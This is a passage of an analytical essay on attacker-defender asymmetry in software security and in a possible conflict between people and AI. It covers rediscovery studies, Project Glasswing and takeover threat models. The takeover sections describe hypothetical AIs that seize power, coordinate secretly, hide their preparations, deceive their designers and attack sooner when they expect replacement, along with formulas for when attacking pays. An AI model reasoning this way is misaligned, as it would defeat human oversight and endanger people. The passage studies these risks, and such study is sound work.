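None of these researchers gives a date. Guo and colleagues say "short term" without specifying a number of years, and Garfinkel and Dafoe name a condition that defenders must meet.

Anderson's example shows how much the answer can vary. Paddy searches for 1,000 hours a year and Brian for 10 million, in software with a million bugs. Suppose AI speeds up both searches by the same factor, and each spends one year on the original software. At ten times their old speed, Paddy can expect to find nine bugs that Brian has missed, up from one. At 100 times, Brian finds 63% of the bugs, but Paddy can expect to find 37 that Brian has missed. At 1,000 times, Brian finds almost all the bugs, and Paddy has less than a 5% chance of finding even one that Brian has missed.

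Brian would reach that point in three years if AI made searching ten times as productive every year, or in ten years if productivity only doubled annually. A defender with no more time than Paddy would need searching to become about 17 million times as productive, which would take 24 years of doubling. Attackers might therefore keep the advantage only briefly against the largest software companies, but for decades against small ones that have to find their own flaws.

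In the queue model, a defender who is ahead can always fall behind again if attackers speed up, or if developers using AI write so much new code that flaws arrive faster than the defender can patch them. Majumdar and Chavan's defender can also lose an advantage, because the deterrence threshold rises whenever attacks become cheaper or more profitable.

Getting better at finding flaws doesn't remove the delay in installing patches. Even if a software company found and fixed the last flaw in its product today, a hospital that took 471 days to install the patch would remain exposed throughout that time.

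## What the asymmetry implies for AI that acts against people

Most of the attackers described so far were people who wanted data, money or to sabotage equipment such as centrifuges, and most of their victims recovered. A misaligned AI might go further and become hostile, which here means trying to take power from people altogether, so that they can no longer overrule it or switch it off. No AI has done this, so the debate relies on models, history and thought experiments, and well-informed people reach very different conclusions.

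### The argument for pessimism

The pessimistic argument applies the old maxim to the whole of society. It has three premises:

1. A hostile AI could choose among many routes to power, such as breaking into computers, taking control of weapons, persuading people or spreading a disease.
2. One success may be enough, and people may be unable to reverse it.
3. Defenders have to guard every route while also obeying the law, keeping people alive and running an economy.

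If all three claims are true, a hostile AI has the advantage over defenders of equal ability. The argument combines coverage asymmetry with focus asymmetry. Both are worse for defenders here because defeat would be permanent, leaving them no chance to learn from it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, called the argument the "single domain theorem" in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*. According to the theorem, if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for a takeover, then the defence as a whole has failed. The word "theorem" overstates this, because the conclusion follows from the meaning of "sufficient for a takeover". People disagree about whether such a domain exists and how hard it would be for attackers to win there.

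Any real route would probably have several steps. Suppose there are four routes of ten steps each. An AI with a 90% chance of passing each step would have an 82% chance of completing at least one route, while an AI with a 70% chance per step would have only an 11% chance. Both figures assume that the AI can try all four routes. If people shut it down the first time they catch it, it gets only one attempt, and the chances fall to 35% and 3% respectively. Having several routes therefore helps the attacker much less if one failure ends the campaign.

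The Observatory thought the law would be a heavy burden on defenders. The owners of a defensive AI are liable for what it does, so it can't break into a stranger's computer to stop an attack. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed similar advantages for AIs outside human control in a passage that Max Ra quoted on the AI Alignment Forum. Such AIs could steal resources, lie to people and cause wars or blackouts, and they would not have to get people with different aims to agree.

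But the law also helps defenders. They can raise money openly, hire staff, speak with some public credibility and ask the authorities for help. A hostile AI that steals a server can't get the police to help it keep the server. Defenders would have a harder time against an AI that gained power legally, because nobody would have the authority to stop it.

### Winning by numbers

A hostile AI might not need the asymmetry. Holden Karnofsky (2022) argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI would be dangerous even if it could do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. In the usual scenario, by contrast, one AI becomes vastly more intelligent than any person and invents weapons nobody can resist.

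Developing such a system would cost far more than running it. On the estimates Karnofsky used, the computers that trained the first one could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so they might soon number in the billions. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

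He assumed for the sake of argument that the AIs would want to do this and would work together, and left the reasons for later. This is a big assumption, because several hundred million copies that did what people wanted would be an equally large defence.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned how directly intelligence brings power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of that difference comes from what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project, which developed the atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

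This argument is a good reply to the idea that one very clever AI would quickly overpower everyone, but a weaker one to Karnofsky, because several hundred million AIs would amount to a society of their own. Grace accepted that large groups of AI systems might make great progress, and guessed that they would share information better than people do. But she expected the systems' owners to sell most of the systems' work, so that the new knowledge would spread through the economy and the owners would keep the money.

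### Copying the attacker's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described conditions under which a hostile AI would have no special advantage. He imagined that hostile AI controlled 1% of the world's resources, while people controlled the other 99% and had aligned AI, which does what they intend. If the people split into 99 groups, each a match for the hostile AI, there would be no reason for any group to do worse than the AI did. Each of the 100 sides should therefore finish with about 1% of the influence, which would leave people with 99%.

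The strategy-stealing argument, which Christiano took from Jessica Taylor, requires that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much influence. That influence must be flexible, so that they can decide later how to use it. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

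Ways of making money are easy to copy. If a hostile AI finds a profitable investment, an aligned AI can make the same one, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead." Neither side has to defend every possible point of attack, so coverage asymmetry doesn't arise.

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He considered a failure of alignment the most important. If people can build clever AI but can't make it do what they intend, building a very clever AI is a strategy that helps only those who share its aims. Several other exceptions arise because people care about more than winning.

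| What people care about | What a hostile AI could do that they could not copy | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | Threaten people, or the ecosystems they depend on | Could work both ways, since machines need complex infrastructure |
| Talking to one another | Change what people want, so that their own AI works for different ends | People could isolate themselves but might refuse to |
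| Keeping the world intact | Threaten to destroy it unless it gets an equal share | Possibly a big problem |
| Avoiding disasters | Use productive technology that carries a risk of catastrophe | Probably a small problem, because deliberate destruction is easier |
| Living well now | Devote everything to gaining influence over the future | A one-time gain, which the majority might recover through taxes |

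In the last row, people devote a tenth of their resources to influencing the future and spend the rest on living, while the AI devotes all of its resources to influencing the future. An AI that starts with 1% of the resources then ends up with about 9% of the influence, and one that starts with 10% ends up with 53%.

The threats in the table give an AI an advantage like the one a hostage-taker has over the police, who could in principle threaten the hostages too but would gain nothing by it. Extra resources don't remove this asymmetry, but they may let people find and stop the AI before it can make a credible threat.

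Wei Dai, a researcher commenting on the post, argued that people make mistakes about their own interests, and that an AI that respects their wishes will respect those mistakes too. Wei Dai added that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the instruction he had in mind was closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company". The AI would choose the strategy, and its owner would not have to understand it. Wei Dai thought this stretched the idea of respecting people's wishes, and the two did not settle the matter.

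Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to be useful. He also pointed out that a large majority can forbid a minority's actions as well as copy them, just as most countries forbid people to build bombs.

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that a defensive AI needs roughly every capability of the AI it defends against, because both must understand the same systems and look for the same weaknesses. If so, weak AI can't protect people from strong AI, and the defender has to build something that would be dangerous if it were misaligned. The post's own counterexample is formal verification, which rules out whole classes of software flaws without anyone having to find and exploit each one, but nobody has an equivalent proof against persuasion.

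### When most of the computing power is on the other side

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, similarly concluded from the case of North Korea that the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He noted that the country's leader is among the most misaligned people who ever lived and has more than 50 nuclear bombs. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per person.

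The same would be true of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Barak accepted that if only one existed and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed." But if many governments and companies had one, he argued, people could survive a hostile one if the defenders' systems had much more computing power. AI may multiply an attacker's abilities by more than a defender's, but only by a finite amount, so a large enough lead in computing power should still be enough.

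Barak had other reasons for optimism. The difficulty of an attack may rise faster than the damage it does, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing them in many small attacks. Attackers are also not always limited by intelligence. Better intelligence would often have helped the defenders most, and Barak suggested that the attackers at Pearl Harbor and on 11 September 2001 might not have attacked if they had been better at predicting the results.

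The defenders' lead depends greatly on how much computing power goes to defence. Barak divided computing power into attack, defence, and neutral work such as making money. If the attacker has 1% of the total and everyone else has 99%, but only a tenth of that 99% goes to defence, the defenders' lead is about 10 to 1 rather than 99 to 1.

In Clark and Konrad's contest, a side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the effort there. If both sides spread their effort evenly over ten fronts, a defender with a 99 to 1 lead in effort holds all ten 90% of the time, but one with a 9.9 to 1 lead does so only 38% of the time. Society could presumably move more computing power to defence in an emergency if it recognised the emergency soon enough. Barak wanted people to commit a high, fixed share of computing power to safety in advance.

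Karnofsky had already considered the hope that a balance of power among many AI owners would prevent disaster. He thought it a reasonable reply to many fears about new weapons, but no help if the AIs sided with one another against people. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people, and all the computing power Barak assigned to defence would at once be used against people.

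A milder version of that problem can arise without a conspiracy. If companies train their systems in similar ways, the systems may share defects, just as a single flaw may open a hundred entrances that run the same software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a system may not stay aligned once it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Barak's argument therefore depends on knowing which side each AI is on, a condition he set himself.

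Progress might also change the ratio that defenders need. Barak rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that civilisation will by default be devastated once technology reaches some level. He expected aligned AI to discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. One reader replied that the number of people one evil person can kill has been rising throughout history. North Korea is an awkward example here because it is poor and isolated but has kept its nuclear weapons despite decades of pressure from much richer countries.

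*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns that even if every AI obeys its owner, the number of systems able to improve themselves may keep growing unless somebody acts to prevent it. Some owners might want their AI to take power for them, and alignment would then help the attacker.

### Six centuries of war

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that predictions that a new technology will let attackers win have a poor record. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. A terrorist can now carry more computing power in a pocket than IBM had produced in total by then, but attackers have not taken over the internet and defenders have not eliminated them. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from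 swords to aircraft.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation was that every attacker is also a defender. An army that conquers territory has to hold it, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and threatens everyone who has it.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* argues that shifts in the balance tend to correct themselves, because the more damage a new weapon threatens, the more its victims can afford to spend on stopping it. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any remedy that costs less than the carriers it would otherwise lose.

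Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, welcomed the attempt to use evidence but doubted that war deaths measure the balance between offence and defence. The balance concerns a particular pair of opponents, and its relation to deaths is unclear. Strong defences in the First World War made the fighting longer and may have made it deadlier. O'Keefe also considered territory as a measure, noting that Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have held 100,000 years ago.

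Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, pointed to technologies that clearly changed the balance for a time, such as castles and the cannon that later broke them. But he agreed that such changes don't reliably make large wars more frequent or more intense.

O'Keefe's most damaging objection is that a temporary advantage may be enough. Many societies disappeared because a neighbour was stronger for a few years, and it didn't help them that others later matched that neighbour's strength. A long-run average hides this because someone survived each time to record what happened. Tabarrok's self-correcting market has the same weakness. The navy can buy a remedy for the drones only if one exists and arrives before the navy is destroyed.

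A hostile AI also wouldn't always have to defend itself against its own weapons. O'Keefe gave the crude example of an AI that made the air unbreathable, which would harm people far more than machines. Tabarrok's explanation for past stability covers attackers who need roughly the same things as their victims. The essayist Gwern Branwen made a similar point about nuclear weapons so large or radioactive that no sane government has a use for them. Their absence from the historical record doesn't show that nobody could build them.

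O'Keefe also saw that wars killing more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population did not occur between 1400 and 1600, but happened several times a century afterwards. A reader suggested another cause for this trend. Modern wars involve many countries at once, so they look worse in a global count even if they are no worse for the countries fighting them. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5% of the country's population, but it hardly affected the global figure because it involved only one country.

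Tabarrok's history is good evidence against expecting every new technology to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It is much weaker evidence about a conflict between people and AI, because a single failure would be enough for disaster and the opponent would be unlike any in the record.

### How far behind a defender can be

O'Keefe's temporary advantage is the subject of a model by two philosophers, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein. They asked whether one AI would overpower all others or several would survive, which they called the "polarity problem". In the simplest version, two power-seeking AIs appear, one after the other. The earlier one attacks as soon as it can, and it wins unless the later one has already completed a defence. Three lengths of time decide the outcome:

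- AT is the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- DT is the time it takes to plan and set up a defence.
- LT is the lag, or how far the later AI is behind the earlier one.

The earlier AI wins if

AT < LT + DT

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20, a defender that is five days behind finishes on day 25 and survives. One that is 15 days behind finishes on day 35, which is too late. The time the AIs need to become powerful doesn't matter if it is the same for both, because it delays both equally.

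Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treated them as uncertain. The first two rows of the table are their examples, and the other rows apply the same method to lags between those two. The figures are averages, given in days for illustration, and each has a typical error of one to three days.

| Lag (LT) | Attack time (AT) | Defence time (DT) | Chance that the earlier AI wins |
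|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 30 | 3 | 32% |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 75% |

In the last three rows, the defence is almost certain to succeed when the lag is 15 days but will probably fail when it is 30, even though defending takes only a tenth as long as attacking. A head start can therefore matter more than an advantage in the contest itself. The lag is likely to be shorter if many companies are building similar systems, and longer if progress comes in sudden jumps.

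Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought there was a provisional case that defence would take longer than attack. They relied on Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If DT is longer than AT, the earlier AI wins even with no lag. But by the same argument, DT might become shorter than AT once both sides had invested enough.

An AI that can win may still decide not to attack. Let W be the value it places on winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. An attack is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

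(N − F) ÷ (W − F)

If winning is worth 100 to an AI, peace 60 and failure nothing, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of winning for acting against people to be worth more than peace. If failure is worth 55, because little happens to an AI that tries and fails, it needs only about an 11% chance. This is the error-cost asymmetry again, and people can try to change it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought that changing an AI's expectations about success and punishment might be more feasible than changing the three times directly.

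Having more rivals also discourages attack. An AI with an independent 80% chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 33% chance of beating them all, and it would have to divide its resources among the attacks. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has a further reason to work on its defences, since someone else may be about to attack it.

The defender in this model is another AI, and people are mostly bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively thought people would still be safer with many AIs than with one. If one AI in ten is aligned, a world that one AI dominates has a 10% chance of being safe, while a world with many powerful AIs will include some that argue for people's interests. People might survive as part of a coalition, as small countries do. But they might also become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs, and the unaligned AIs might join forces.

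### The fear of being caught

Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to verify how people use AI hardware, generalised the point about punishment in *Multipolar Civilisation Depends on Maintaining an Attacker's Dilemma* (2026). Cankaya argued that a world of many powers can be stable if each expects that, if it attacked, it would probably be found out and lose more than it gained. This disputes the common view that only an all-powerful enforcer can keep the peace.

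In a simple version, a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection is above

G ÷ (G + L)

If an attacker would lose four times as much by being detected as it would gain by succeeding, a 20% chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain. Cankaya built on Bejtlich's intruder's dilemma and wanted the chance of detection to rise with the size and number of attacks. A plot that involves many people is easier to discover because any of them can expose it, as Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance. Defenders can also keep quiet about how much they can detect, so a potential attacker has to guess.

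Detecting cheating is not enough. Police, employers and friends punish or exclude individuals who cheat, and governments would need comparable ways to do this to one another. Cankaya acknowledged that some actors cheat out of spite or because of old grievances, or misjudge their own interests.

A commenter objected that the argument works only if the victims survive to punish the attacker. A superintelligence might invent a weapon nobody expected or build up its forces where rivals couldn't see them, perhaps underground or in space. If it won outright, nobody would be left to punish it. The fear of being caught is therefore a better deterrent against attacks that take many visible steps than against a single surprise attack, and people who rely on it need to notice the preparations.

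### Would an AI attacker be single-minded?

Focus asymmetry might not favour a hostile AI, because it would usually also have to do the work people run it for. If it neglected that work, its owners might replace it with a better product. Even in Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to win.

This could reverse one of Christiano's exceptions. An AI with 1% of the world's resources ends up with about 9% of the influence if it devotes everything to the future and people devote a tenth. If its assigned work leaves it free to divert only a twentieth of its resources, it ends up with 0.5%. A defensive AI can have security as its only job, so it need not be short of attention, though it still has to avoid causing outages and obey the law.

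A hostile AI would also have to avoid notice while it prepared. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, experts disagree on whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control, since it would have reasons to deceive its designers and resist correction.

Karnofsky's AIs also have to trust one another to coordinate, and one critic doubted that AIs could build this trust by any method that people could not also use to learn their plans. Suppose a plot involves 1,000 AIs and each has a 0.1% chance of giving it away. If those chances are independent, the plot stays secret only 37% of the time. If the AIs are identical copies in identical situations, they may all keep the secret or all reveal it, and the chance of secrecy rises towards 99.9%. Conspiracy should therefore be easier among copies of one model than among models from rival companies. Christiano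 noted that AIs might also have aims that are simpler to state than people's, which would make it easier for them to compromise.

Few AIs may want power over people. Grace distinguished systems that pursue a goal by every available means from those that merely behave as if they had one. An AI might plan Walmart's business very well without considering how to take over the world for Walmart's benefit, because nobody designed it to behave that way. An AI's goals might also be short-term. A chess player who cares only about winning the current game has no reason to raise money for better lessons.

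In 2022 she described a safer future in which most customers wanted AI that only turned an input into an output. That prediction now looks wrong, because companies use agents that plan and act, and the British government wants to use agents to defend its networks. But the distinction still holds, because an agent with a task does not necessarily seek unlimited power.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reviews the argument that almost any final goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost everything. One objection is that specialised work may usually bring an AI closer to its goal than general power would. Another is that moderate power may do nearly as well as extreme power. The paper questions the second objection for open-ended goals, because more resources always advance them, and concludes that people should at least take the risk of a takeover seriously.

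Some of these constraints might make an AI attack sooner. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects people to replace it has little to lose. In the formula for deciding whether to attack, the value of peace might fall from 60 to 2, so a 2% chance of winning would be enough. People who fear such an attack have more reason to shut AIs down early, which gives the AIs more reason to hurry. An AI might also attack too soon because it was overconfident or misunderstood its situation.

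Attacks with such poor odds would nearly always fail, and people would learn about the danger from each failure. But if people ignored these failures and 35 AIs each made one independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be slightly above 50%.

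## Who finds and fixes software flaws first

Much of the disagreement about coverage asymmetry is about measurable facts. If defenders usually find the flaws that attackers would have used, and fix them in time, it hardly matters that an attacker needs only one. But it matters a great deal if software has so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, as in Anderson's model, or if customers take months to install each fix. The race models of 2026 can produce either result, depending on the numbers used.

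The total number of flaws and the rediscovery rate are connected. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Similarly, if one team finds A flaws, another finds D, and C of them are the same, the total number of flaws is roughly

A × D ÷ C

If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and five of the flaws are the same, the program probably contains about 2,000. If 50 are the same, it probably contains about 200. The estimate assumes that both teams search at random. Teams that look in the same easy places will find many of the same flaws even if thousands of harder ones remain.

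### Whether flaws run out

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla doubted that finding flaws made software safer. Telling the maker about a flaw leads to a patch, but the announcement also reveals the flaw to attackers, and many customers are slow to install patches. Keeping quiet about the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it later.

Let p be the chance that an attacker does so, S the harm attackers do while only they know of the flaw, and H the harm they do once it is public. Telling the maker reduces the expected harm only if

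p × (S + H) > H

If attackers do as much harm in secret as they do after publication, p has to be above 50%. If p is only 10%, they have to do more than nine times as much harm in secret as after publication.

Rescorla expected that if flaws were running out, people would find fewer of them as a program aged. He tested this on a US government database from 2003. He found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, which had 111 known flaws, or in Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He also pooled all 1,391 usable flaws, knowing that this would exaggerate any decline. On the resulting curve, half the flaws are found in a little under three years.

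He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding flaws. This is weaker than showing that flaws don't run out. The samples were small, and nobody had recorded how hard people were searching. If the number of searchers doubles while the number of flaws halves, the rate of discovery stays the same.

Rescorla also assumed that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that experience had taught him "very much the opposite", because the bugs he found tended to be ones that others would find too. Rescorla replied that more study was needed to know how often different people find the same flaw.

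Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used better data to test whether flaws run out. They traced each flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, through the records of every change to the code. This let them date flaws more reliably than Rescorla could, because his database often omitted older versions with the same flaw.

Ozment and Schechter studied 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 of which were already in the first version they examined. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and only 28 in the second. The time between these reports grew from about 20 days at the start to about 42 by the end. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people had found 68% of the old flaws, which would leave about 41 still in the code after seven and a half years.

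So flaws can run out, but here they ran out slowly. Half the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier paper by Ozment, used less data and predicted a faster decline. Ozment later told readers to use the new results instead. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure the effort spent looking for flaws either, so the decline could partly reflect fading interest in old code.

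*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. This suggests that the improvement came largely from repairing old code. A company that keeps replacing its code may see less improvement.

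### How often two people find the same flaw

Governments that collect zero-days for spying need to know the rediscovery rate. If others soon find the same flaws, keeping them secret leaves the public exposed for little benefit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, drew on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. BUSBY is the study's invented name for the group that built the collection.

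For a given stock of zero-days, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% within a year. An exploit and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives the figures for other periods as less than 1% in 90 days and 40% over the whole life of the collection. (The VEP is the process by which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw.)

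The annual rate can be misleading. At a steady 5.7% a year, only about 8% of flaws would become public within 18 months, but Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter of exploits don't last that long. This is probably partly because a stock includes flaws that have already survived for years, while others may be about to find a newly found flaw. Ablon noted in a conference presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the choice of time interval can change the rediscovery rate significantly.

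Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported much higher rates in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that 15–20% had at least two independent finders within a year.

The two studies counted different things. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at public records of popular software, in which a developer marks a second report of the same flaw as a duplicate. Many people who send such reports compete for rewards and search the same programs with similar tools. RAND compared one skilled group's private collection with what the public knew. If a foreign spy agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret, RAND would not have counted a rediscovery. Ablon, presenting *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* at a conference, said that comparing several private collections would have been ideal.

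The kinds of flaw differed too. People had built working exploits from BUSBY's flaws, whereas a public bug list also contains many flaws that an attacker would ignore. An executive of Exodus, a company that sells zero-days, disputed RAND's figures in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, saying that the average life of a zero-day was closer to one year, with a maximum of three.

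Under Rescorla's rule, a 5.7% chance of rediscovery would justify telling the maker only if secret attacks did more than 16.5 times as much harm as public ones. At 20%, the threshold would be four times as much harm. But these are one-year rates, and a flaw that stays secret for ten years has far longer to be rediscovered. At RAND's 40% for the whole life of the collection, the threshold would be one and a half times.

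Both studies also predate modern AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do. If they do, the 2017 rates are too low for today, and a secret zero-day is less useful to a spy.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. This created a natural experiment in what happens when some defenders get a much better tool. In one US government test of exploit-writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's best public model at the time and 21.4 for a leading Chinese model.

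The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself; Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network-equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. IBM announced in May that it had joined. Partners could use the model to defend their own software and open-source software. Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese and Russian companies from using any of its models.

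Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used this difference in access in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026). He compared the 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms by how much each group's disclosures grew from the six months before the launch to the six months after. If one group's disclosures triple while the other's rise by half, the first group's have doubled relative to the second's, and he would attribute that doubling to the model.

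The 13 firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 46% to 230%. Adding Russian firms didn't change the result, but this is a weak check because the nine Russian firms had only ten recorded flaws in total in the period. Mosk found no effect when he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, which suggests that the two groups' disclosures weren't already diverging.

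Most of the extra flaws don't seem to have been trivial or old. The number of flaws that could do serious damage rose about two and a half times. Flaws that take an understanding of what a program is meant to do to find rose about as much as those a machine can confirm by crashing the program. Disclosures of flaws that had waited more than three months did not rise, as they would have if the firms had been clearing out old reports. The firms' own staff went from finding about four flaws per firm each month to finding 32.

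It is less certain how much of this was due to Mythos Preview. Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for that, the increase he attributed to Mythos Preview fell to about 60%. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, it was about 40%, though that comparison covers only the first two months after the launch. In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, which it did not name and which may have included some of the 26 firms. Monthly disclosures by Oracle, one of the 26, rose from 28 before the launch to 718 that summer.

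### Whether repairs kept up

A flood of reports could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. Mosk tested whether this happened by looking at flaws that software makers received through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on reports from outside researchers. The Glasswing firms fixed these flaws as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Organisations that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Ubuntu, had no access to the model but still shipped half of the fixes within a day of publication.

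Finding software flaws may already have become easier than fixing them. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still secret. Mosk's estimate covers only flaws that the 13 firms had fixed and disclosed, and it implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that pace, publishing 10,000 would take 21 months, although disclosures sped up over the summer.

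The firms' success also affected people who look for flaws in other companies' software, often for a reward. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, compared with researchers who hadn't worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were no more likely to stop work.

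If that pattern holds, companies without the model may benefit from researchers who start looking for flaws in their code instead. The shift is large in percentage terms but small in absolute terms, because most researchers report few flaws. Even those who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported only about one fewer flaw in it every two years. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch.

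### What attackers did with the extra flaws

Rescorla had feared that publishing more flaws would cause more break-ins. Mosk found no sign of this in the first months of Glasswing. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' published flaws by the end of the first month after publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But in a separate comparison with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change.

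A lower share of flaws being exploited doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks. Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4%. If AI adds 1,200 flaws that no attacker is using, the share drops to 0.6%, but the victims of the original 14 are no better off. This dilution could account for most of the fall that Mosk measured. He called the decline suggestive rather than established.

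Another weakness of the comparison with Chinese firms is that evidence of attacks on their products, many of them routers and cameras, tends to appear months after a flaw is published. In the period Mosk compared, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, against 59 of the Glasswing firms'. With large firms outside China as the comparison, the share exploited within three months also fell by about two thirds, but the fall in the share exploited within one month was too uncertain to count as a clear result.

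The number of exploited flaws is better evidence about harm, but it is imprecise because attacks on new flaws are rare. The Glasswing firms' products had only about four exploited zero-days a month, so Mosk could rule out a doubling of attacks on them but not a moderate rise or fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-day attacks they used by September, so even a very successful search for flaws would not have stopped those attacks yet.

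It seems clearer that attackers did not rush to use the new flaws, even though the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk thinks one would expect this if attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. AI agents could remove that limit, and Murphy and Stone expect them to.

### From a published fix to a protected computer

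The table gives Mosk's figures for flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers had exploited by late October 2026. It shows how long customers had to install a patch between publication and the first public evidence of an attack.

| Maker of the affected software | Exploited flaws | Already exploited when published | First evidence within 90 days | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
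| Glasswing firms | 221 | 57% | 76% | 0 days |
| 26 large firms outside China | 75 | 44% | 77% | 6 days |
| Chinese firms | 63 | 25% | 38% | 175 days |
| All others | 1,265 | 41% | 66% | 17 days |

For more than half of the exploited flaws in the Glasswing firms' software, even a customer who installed the patch on the day of publication might have been too late. Customers would have been fully protected only if the maker had found the flaw before attackers did. For the rest, it matters how quickly customers install the patch. Hospitals take 471 days on average, which would leave them open to nearly all these attacks.

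Attackers exploited only 2.4% of the Glasswing firms' published flaws. A customer who knew in advance which ones could ignore the rest, but nobody can reliably predict which flaws attackers will use. According to a widely used scoring system, the extra flaws of 2026 were about as likely to be attacked as earlier ones, yet Mosk found no sign that attackers were using them.

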